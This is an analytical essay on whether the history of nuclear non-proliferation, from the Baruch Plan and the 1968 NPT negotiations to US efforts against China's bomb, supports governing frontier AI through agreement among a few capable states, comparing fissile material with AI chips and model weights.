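# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI governance: which states decided, which were left out, and whether the pattern fits frontier AI

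## The claim, and the nuclear and AI terms it rests on

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its main legal instrument is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every country has now joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons, considerably fewer than people once expected. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

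A common argument is that a few capable states agreed to contain nuclear weapons and the rest followed, so an agreement on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) needs only the United States, China and perhaps Europe. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the core claim: "Once China and the US lead, the rest of the world will follow."

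A better version of the claim than that slogan starts with the fact that only a few states can build the most capable systems. Despite their other disputes, these states share an interest in keeping the capability rare, since every new possessor reduces their advantage and adds another source of danger. They can offer protection and technology to governments that accept a deal, and deny the necessary inputs to those that refuse. If all of this is true, universal consent isn't needed at the start. The capable states need to agree with each other and then use their leverage to bring in the others.

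The political scientist Daniel Verdier worked out the leverage part formally for the nuclear case. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the whole arrangement as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy restraint from everyone else. Take two rival states, each deciding whether to build a bomb at cost *c*. A state that arms alone gains *z* in influence over its rival, and a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *z*. If both arm, neither gains anything and both have paid *c*. The nuclear powers offer a payment *a* for signing and disarming, and threaten a sanction *d* for refusing. (A further sanction awaits any signatory that inspectors catch cheating.) Signing is worth a state's while only if

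*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

or, in words, if the carrot and the stick together at least match what the state would gain by arming.

Countries differ in *z*. Mexico and Senegal had little to fear from their neighbours and ratified quickly on the treaty's ordinary terms. South Korea wanted more. It gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to maintain its military presence. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. A single treaty generous enough to satisfy the most reluctant state would give every other state more than it needed to join. In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers therefore do best by offering a standard treaty to the easy cases, making private deals with harder ones, and excluding and punishing the states that would demand too much.

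Verdier's model, though, assumes that the nuclear powers act as a single player and leaves out the bargaining among them. That may be a tolerable simplification for the late 1960s, but for AI the main question is whether Washington and Beijing can act as one player. The leverage is also not enough by itself. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose theory of superpower "collusion" is among the works that Maddux and Macdonald (2017) discuss in *Article Review Forum 68*, hold that collusion only really works if most other states comply voluntarily, as part of a bargain they can accept.

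### Who uses the precedent, and for what

People who want to restrain a race to advanced AI and people who want to win one both use the nuclear comparison. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as an example for an international AI institution, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, cites both proposals but rejects the comparison. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison throughout government rhetoric and policy debate.

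Scholars use the analogy more deliberately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, wrote the broadest survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them by problem. Some draw on physicists' attempts at secrecy in the 1940s and the failed American plan for international control of atomic energy. Others borrow from nuclear strategy, or design international institutions modeled on the IAEA and the NPT. A newer group bases domestic safety rules on the regulation of nuclear power plants.

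Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz answers that much of the literature doesn't depend on close similarity. Writers borrow nuclear vocabulary. For example, one group adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Writers also treat failed nuclear policies as warnings, since a failure in one field can be instructive in another. And they justify bold proposals by pointing out that statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body.

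That is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't cover the argument about a few capable states. The claim that a small group will suffice now because one sufficed then is a prediction. It is justified only if the small group did suffice, and if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that made it suffice.

### The nuclear side

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Enrichment, now done mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, raises that share to around 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for a typical weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that few states have been able to enrich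 uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale, which makes denying inputs effective.

Klyman and Piliero also draw too hard a line between peaceful and military nuclear technology when they say AI has no equivalent. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Governments had to negotiate where the line lay, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over it.

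Safeguards are the checks the IAEA runs to make sure nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes material accountancy as central to them. A state declares its nuclear material and the agency tracks the quantities. Inspectors visit to compare the records with the material on site, and seals and cameras guard against tampering between visits. National governments, not the IAEA, decide who may buy a centrifuge. They do this through export controls, which they often coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

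The NPT divides its members into two classes. In the treaty text that UNODA, the UN disarmament office, publishes, Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet the definition, and any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The obligations that matter most here are these:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make them.
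- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. No member of either class may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissile material, or with specialised equipment for producing it, unless safeguards cover the material.
- Article IV: all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share technology for it.
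- Article VI: all members will negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology and a promise, with no deadline or numerical target, that the armed states would work towards disarming. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), considers this exchange central to the treaty and thinks it is in trouble. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), he calls the failure of that year's review conference "another blow". It was the third in a row to close without an agreed outcome document. Article X also allows unhappy members to withdraw on three months' notice.

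Article VI concerns arms control rather than non-proliferation. Arms control means limits that states accept on weapons they already have. One example was New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern about China's nuclear build-up. China therefore influenced the outcome although it was never a party to the treaty.

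The popular AI argument tends to conflate non-proliferation with arms control. An agreement between the United States and China to keep advanced chips from everyone else would be non-proliferation, while an agreement to stop training more powerful models themselves would be arms control. A good record of keeping a technology from other countries is weak evidence that two rivals will restrain themselves.

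The estimates of each state's nuclear arsenal come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). All are approximate and refer to January 2026.

| State | First test | Usable warheads | All warheads, including retired | Position in the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
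| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 | Joined, then announced withdrawal |
| Total | | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

Russia and the United States together have about 83 percent of the usable warheads and almost 86 percent of the total. These shares don't measure political weight. North Korea has half a percent of the world's warheads, but every government in its region treats it as a bigger problem than that share suggests.

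### The AI side

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model works through enormous amounts of data. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and then to run it. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Several governments have used thresholds of around 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny.

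The work runs on AI chips, processors that do very many calculations in parallel. Capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100 chip from the American designer Nvidia. Belfield thinks another ten-thousandfold increase in training compute is possible by 2030, and that a training run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of electricity. Few organisations can pay for training on anything like that scale. Those at the leading edge, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, and Belfield expects regulators to be able to concentrate on five to ten companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. A state has frontier AI mainly in the sense that it has legal authority over the firms that build it.

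The main technical dispute behind the analogy is whether chips can play the role of fissile material. Belfield finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each kind of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. AI Frontiers counters that an export cartel works only when its members control something nobody else can get. It argues that chips don't meet that condition because smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips aren't radioactive, which also makes them harder to detect in transit.

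Much of this disagreement is about different stages, training a model and acquiring one that is already trained. Belfield's concentration figures help show who can train a frontier model, but they are much less useful for judging who can end up with one. Anybody who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is not true of a stolen nuclear warhead, and the developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. Chips still matter somewhat after a model is copied, because running it for millions of users takes a great deal of hardware. But Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their point if large improvements in algorithms broke the link between compute and capability.

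### Holders, suppliers and hold-outs

A state can matter to an agreement as a holder, a supplier or a hold-out. A holder has the capability that the agreement is supposed to control. A supplier has firms that make something others need to build that capability. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier developer to rival the American ones, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. A hold-out has the capability or could build it, and refuses to join the agreement. These roles overlap and change over time. India was already a hold-out from the NPT when it built nuclear weapons, and it has been both a holder and a hold-out since.

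*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) uses a related scheme of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powers that block sales. In her account, without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete. An agreement among holders can therefore fail because a firm in a third country sells the missing part or a government they ignored builds the technology anyway. The test for every case, nuclear or AI, is which holders, suppliers and hold-outs the outcome depended on, why the other states had no say, and what they did next.

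The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China did not join until 1992, and Western Europe was both a target of the rules and a supplier of the technology. "United States, China and Europe" therefore does not describe who wrote the nuclear rules.

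## How the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1946–1970

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, advised by a board that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the authority would have held a worldwide monopoly on most major areas of atomic energy. Its own staff would control the plants and materials needed to make a bomb, so the plan relied much less on inspectors checking on governments. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the design and added penalties for violators, which no Security Council member could veto.

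Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on possessing, making and using nuclear weapons, and measures to check compliance would come afterwards. The order mattered because only the United States had bombs. Baruch's plan would have let it keep them until controls were working, while Gromyko's would have required it to give them up before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Neither government changed its position in the next six months. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and the plan was never adopted.

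In public, Soviet officials objected to losing the veto and to a scheme that, in foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov's view, would preserve the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, accept that explanation and conclude that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. But Soviet archives suggest that fairer terms might not have helped. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway examines the cables between Molotov and Stalin. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He approved an offer of international inspection in November 1946, after one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one. Holloway doesn't take the cables' attention to wording as a sign that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable.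 Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

The United States was the only state with the weapon and had nearly every other member of the commission behind it, but it could not put the weapon under international control because the Soviet Union held out. The Soviet Union was less than three years from its first test, and American intelligence had little idea how close it was. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, notes in Asterisk that a 1949 report, written a few months before the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

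### From the Irish resolution to Geneva

The central idea of the NPT came from Ireland, a small country with no nuclear weapons and no plans for any. Its minister for external affairs, Frank Aiken, won General Assembly resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, 1960 and 1961, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. The 1961 resolution, as summarised in the United Nations' *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, called for a treaty in which nuclear-weapon states would promise not to give others control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT closely follow these promises.

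In the late 1950s, people worried more about the superpowers giving nuclear weapons away than about poor countries building them in secret. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), experts concentrated on American transfers of weapons to West Germany and other NATO members under shared control. The Soviet Union had also promised to help China get the bomb. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, treats both episodes as departures from an older policy. From the start of the nuclear age, each superpower had decided on its own not to give nuclear weapons to states that lacked them, and the treaty would make that policy legally binding.

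By 1963 the worry had widened to countries that might build their own nuclear weapons. In February Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost might fall by 50 to 80 percent. A month later Kennedy warned in public of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, had said in 1960 that no country physically able to make the weapon had so far resisted the temptation, and such forecasts relied on the same assumption.

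Negotiators met in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. The United States and the Soviet Union had set it up by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to the State Department, and their delegates chaired it jointly. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had five seats each, and eight non-aligned countries had the rest: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France left its seat empty, and China was not invited. From July 1965 to April 1968 the committee spent nearly all its time on the treaty, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009).

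The smaller states had some say over the terms before serious drafting began. In 1965 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which set out five principles for the treaty. It should have no loopholes, strike an acceptable balance between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, include workable provisions to make it effective, and leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. Most of the later complaints were about the balance of obligations. Shaker, who sat through much of the Geneva talks as an Egyptian delegate, built his standard history of the negotiations, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), around the five principles.

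### The deal between Washington and Moscow

The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented a rival draft in September. The two sides were deadlocked over nuclear sharing within NATO. Washington wanted to keep open the option of a Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. Moscow considered the fleet a form of proliferation and, above all, a way for West Germany to gain access to nuclear weapons.

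The fullest account of how they got past this is a declassified internal history by ACDA, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. By the summer of 1966 the agency had concluded that the Multilateral Force would not go ahead. That autumn Secretary of State Dean Rusk met Gromyko, by then foreign minister, who proposed that the treaty state what it prohibited and leave out what it allowed. This suited both governments. The Soviet Union got a text that ruled out the fleet, and the United States didn't have to renounce the fleet in public, which the State Department considered too great a concession. NATO could also keep its existing arrangements. By December the two sides had provisional wording for Articles I and II.

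Those existing arrangements included American bombs on allied soil and training for allied forces in how to use them. The United States had to explain how this was consistent with a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anybody. It said it would keep control of the bombs unless there was a decision to go to war, and then the treaty "would no longer be controlling". William Foster, the director of ACDA, gave this and other interpretations to his Soviet counterpart, Ambassador Roshchin, in April 1967. Roshchin neither accepted nor rejected them, and remarked only that one side's interpretations did not bind the other. The two superpowers therefore agreed on the treaty's wording but left open what it meant for the arrangement they had argued about most.

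America's allies knew about the talks but had no part in the wording. West Germany's chancellor was angry enough to attack Foster personally in public.

Inspections were harder to agree on than transfers. The Soviet Union refused to accept any on its own territory and rejected inspections by Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, which it regarded as allies inspecting one another. By the spring of 1967 the two sides were no closer to a solution, so Foster pressed Roshchin to publish what they had. Moscow hesitated for two months, apparently because of the Arab-Israeli war that June, and would not sign a joint document. So the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts on 24 August 1967, with safeguards still to be settled. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, Lyndon Johnson said that even one nuclear-armed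 nation was too many, but that the issue now was whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse. The co-chairmen brought revised texts to the committee in January and March 1968, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

### What the other states asked for

Few of the states that would have to give something up liked the draft. ACDA officials tracked these states' demands, and the final text shows how far each was met.

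| Demand | Who pressed for it | What the 1968 treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Access to civilian nuclear technology | Non-nuclear states generally | Article IV: a right to it, and a duty on all members to help |
| Specific disarmament steps, such as a test ban or an end to making fissile material for weapons | Sweden, India and others | Article VI: talks in good faith, with no named step and no date |
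| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Most non-aligned states | Nothing |
| A guarantee of help against nuclear attack | India and other non-aligned states | Nothing; a separate Security Council resolution |
| Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states too | India, Canada | Nothing |
| A way out, or an end date, if disarmament stalled | Italy, Japan, West Germany | A 25-year term and a review conference after five years |
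| Freedom to set off nuclear explosions for mining or construction | Brazil, India | A ban, with a promise in Article V of explosion services from the nuclear powers |

Civilian nuclear technology was the easiest concession for the superpowers, since both were already exporting it. In May 1967 the Americans accepted a short Soviet draft of Article IV, which covered the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to exchange information about it. At the end of May 1968, largely to satisfy Mexico and other non-nuclear states, the superpowers agreed to add equipment and materials to the final article, along with a request that members consider the needs of developing regions. Italy's foreign minister went further, proposing that the nuclear powers sell fissile material below the market price and put part of the proceeds into a UN fund for poor countries. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency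 thought this was too large a concession to make for signatures, and the Soviet Union disliked it as well.

The non-aligned states got a legal obligation on disarmament but almost nothing they could measure. The superpowers' bilateral text had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, as an intention. By 1968 a binding article required states to pursue negotiations, but a state can do that for decades without removing a warhead. Gibbons (2021) describes the clause as a "watered down" response to calls for a real commitment. Italy and Japan had suggested that a country should be free to leave the treaty if there was no progress on disarmament within five years. Rusk told the Italians that Moscow would never agree and that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation.

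Of the non-aligned states' demands, security mattered most to a country giving up the option of a bomb, but it was the one on which they gained least. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered a treaty clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The non-aligned states liked the clause, but the United States objected that it would leave out allies such as West Germany that hosted American bombs. American officials wrote a narrower pledge that autumn but never made it public. Rusk also saw a danger in promising to defend victims of nuclear attack. He did not want a nuclear war just to get India's signature, and he told Gromyko in June 1967 that such a promise could draw the United States into a war with the Soviet Union, for example if the Soviets backed China against India.

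A week after the Assembly vote, the superpowers settled on Security Council resolution 255, which provided for immediate Council action if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. But any nuclear power on the Council could veto that action, even if it was the attacker. Delegates in New York had pointed out that the UN Charter already promised about as much.

### The vote of June 1968

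The General Assembly took up the treaty in late April 1968 and debated it for about five weeks. More than seventy delegations spoke. During the debate, the sponsors softened their resolution so that it commended the treaty instead of endorsing it.

In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968), Sudan's delegate made perhaps the frankest case for voting yes. His government would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals and a pledge never to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, but it supported the treaty anyway. He counted seven more countries that could build the bomb fairly soon, and thought that if one did, others would follow. He warned that if the Assembly delayed, "we may have nothing at all".

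Resistance was strongest, unexpectedly, among the sub-Saharan African delegations. In an internal note, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), French foreign ministry officials reported that nearly all of them wanted to postpone the decision. They were angry with the great powers over South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa still ruled. Washington and Moscow then accepted a few changes to the treaty, which the French thought "more apparent than real". These changes, together with heavy lobbying by both superpowers, gave many governments a pretext to support the treaty.

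On 12 June the Assembly approved the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Albania had sided with China and condemned the principle of the treaty. Cuba gave its clearest explanation in 2002, when it decided to join. Its foreign minister said it had stayed out because the treaty was discriminatory and allowed a "club of nuclear powers", according to the Acronym Institute's *Cuba Announces Intent to Join NPT, September 14*. There is less evidence of Tanzania's and Zambia's reasons. The French officials noted that both had just signed an economic agreement with China, and both belonged to the region that was angry about South West Africa. Either the agreement or that anger could explain their votes.

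Thirteen of the 21 states that abstained were African. France, India, Brazil and Argentina also abstained. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) lists China among the states in favour, but the government in Taipei held China's seat and cast that vote. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also voted in favour. All three later had nuclear weapons, and by some accounts Israel already had a bomb, so we can infer little about a government's intentions from its vote for the treaty in 1968.

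### The cut-off date and the forty ratifications

Two provisions in Article IX determined which states would count as nuclear-weapon states and which could keep the treaty from taking effect. The first limited nuclear-weapon status to countries that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other country could gain the privileges of that status by testing one later. France and China had not helped write this rule and refused to join the treaty, but both met the cut-off and could join as two of the five nuclear-weapon states whenever they chose.

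Changing the list of nuclear-weapon states would be very difficult. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the treaty's members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's governing board. Any one nuclear-weapon state can therefore block an addition. The Soviet Union had originally wanted amendments to bind every member once a majority had approved them, but the non-nuclear states won a concession. Under the final text, as published by the IAEA, amendments bind only the countries that ratify them.

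The treaty would come into force once it had been ratified by any forty signatories in addition to the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, the depositary governments that keep its official papers. West Germany had wanted to require ratification by a majority of the roughly fifty countries with nuclear reactors, which would have given real power to the states most able to build a bomb, but the United States rejected this. As a result, hold-outs could not block the treaty, even by acting together, provided that forty other governments ratified it.

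Latin American governments had just argued over the same question while negotiating their own nuclear-free zone. Brazil wanted the treaty to take effect only after every country in the region had ratified it, and Mexico wanted it to apply immediately to those that accepted it. They compromised by letting each signatory waive Brazil's condition for itself.

Foster saw that with such a low threshold, forty small countries could bring the treaty into force while every country with a serious prospect of building a bomb stayed outside. He privately suggested to Roshchin that neither superpower should deposit its ratification until the two had consulted about the key non-nuclear states. By 10 July 1968, sixty-two countries had signed, but according to the French officials none of the non-nuclear ones was technically advanced enough to make a weapon soon. Japan, Italy and West Germany were waiting,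 and India and Brazil had come out against the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

### Why did so many states stay non-nuclear?

Scholars have offered several explanations of why the treaty worked, partly in answer to different questions. A theory of how the United States and the Soviet Union came to write the treaty need not explain why Mexico signed it or why Sweden never built a bomb.

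Superpower collusion best explains how the treaty was written. Coe and Vaynman (2015) trace this collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation and the trouble it caused within their alliances. The chronology fits this explanation. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty in 1961, but five years of general support produced no agreed text. Once Rusk and Gromyko had dealt with the Multilateral Force, their negotiators had the core articles within about three months. When Pakistan proposed a conference of non-nuclear states in 1966, both superpowers had grave doubts because it might disrupt their private talks, and both abstained. Boudreaux and colleagues add that by the 1960s, unlike in 1946, each superpower could destroy the other, so neither was asking its rival to accept permanent inferiority.

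None of this shows that collusion kept other countries from building bombs. To test whether it did, Coe and Vaynman use a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier studies had not found. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) treats the treaty's own contribution as open to debate.

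There is good evidence that American pressure worked in particular cases. Bell and colleagues (2023), summarising the research, list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their weapons programmes. They also credit American policy with bringing reluctant governments into the NPT. The French account of the 1968 lobbying supports this, although France was staying out of the treaty and had some reason to see other countries' support as bought. Pressure can win a vote or a signature fairly easily, but stopping a programme takes much more, and few such cases are well documented.

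Robichaud considers alliance guarantees important to non-proliferation. The United States offered protection to allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. McNamara's 1963 list of eight countries, which predates the treaty, allows a rough check. China, Israel, India and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Protection explains this split better than technical ability does, because the countries that abstained were industrially advanced. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American guarantees, while Israel, India and South Africa had no formal ones and China had fallen out with its Soviet ally.

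Eight countries is a small sample, though, and the pattern has exceptions. Sweden gave up its programme although it was neutral, and Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO. The effect of guarantees is also hard to separate from the effect of pressure, because a country that depends on American troops has to take American threats seriously. South Korea received both a threat and a promise before it gave up its French plutonium plant, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

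Perhaps most countries didn't want the bomb very much. Robichaud thinks this matters more than anything else. In his view, the great majority weighed the pros and cons, decided against the bomb and stuck with that choice. The first sixty-two signatures support his view, since nearly all came from countries that could not have built a weapon soon and so gave up little by signing.

How much a country wants the bomb depends partly on what its neighbours are doing, as Sudan argued in New York. A government that trusts the states around it to stay non-nuclear has less reason to arm, and the treaty was one source of that trust. Low demand for the bomb can therefore be an effect of the treaty as well as a reason for its success. Comparing members with non-members is also misleading, because the countries keenest on a bomb tended to stay out. Members would look more restrained even if the treaty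 had no effect.

Countries that began a weapons programme and then stopped provide the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. Outside powers deserve much of the credit if these countries stopped after a threat or a new security guarantee, but low demand for the weapons is the better explanation if they stopped without either. On present evidence, low demand probably accounts for most of the countries that never tried, while pressure and protection mattered most for a few capable ones. Collusion between the superpowers made both easier, because a government under pressure from one could not easily turn to the other for help.

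The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation the non-proliferation regime depended on. Gibbons finds little evidence that Russia and China make their reactor customers accept the strictest safeguards. Egypt, for example, has deals for Russian and Chinese help with its planned reactor at El Dabaa even though it has refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

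## China and France: nuclear powers outside the treaty until 1992

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, France and China had not signed it, although both met its definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty could start without them because the only nuclear powers that had to ratify it were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France and China would have given up little by joining, since both would have kept their weapons. But as long as they stayed out, they were not bound by the treaty's promises not to help anyone else build a bomb and not to export fissile material, or the equipment for making it, without safeguards. France largely acted in line with those promises anyway, but China did not, and Pakistan benefited most.

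### Washington looks for a way to stop the Chinese bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000) write in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that he believed even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. Moscow agreed in October 1957 to supply technical data for making nuclear weapons. It cancelled the agreement in June 1959, according to the Chinese account in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, and never handed over the sample bomb it had promised.

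One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy wanted Soviet help in preventing it and raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. That September a State Department planner, George McGhee, suggested helping India test a bomb before China did, so that the first Asian country to test one would be non-communist. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because the United States opposed any further spread of nuclear weapons, and he thought it could not return to that policy once it made an exception.

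By early 1963 American officials were studying the use of force against China's nuclear program. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, produced a list of options that ran from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air strikes on Chinese nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the chiefs called overt force unrealistic. They thought that if the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the war might spread, but that with Soviet cooperation China might quickly give in.

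The administration therefore kept asking Moscow about the Chinese programme. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange of views to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about the Multilateral Force, the planned NATO fleet. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to conclude the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev answered that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", and he would not isolate Beijing over the test ban while France was rejecting it too. Burr and Richelson add that Khrushchev could hardly have plotted against a fellow communist state, however bad relations had become.

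Taiwan was more willing. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on the Chinese plants. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get so far inland, but the two governments agreed to set up a planning group. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

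Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, argued against all this. He expected a Chinese bomb to leave the balance of military power in Asia unchanged. American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so Beijing would have to treat its few weapons as a deterrent against attack. He also thought an American strike on China's nuclear facilities would do serious political damage and might well fail.

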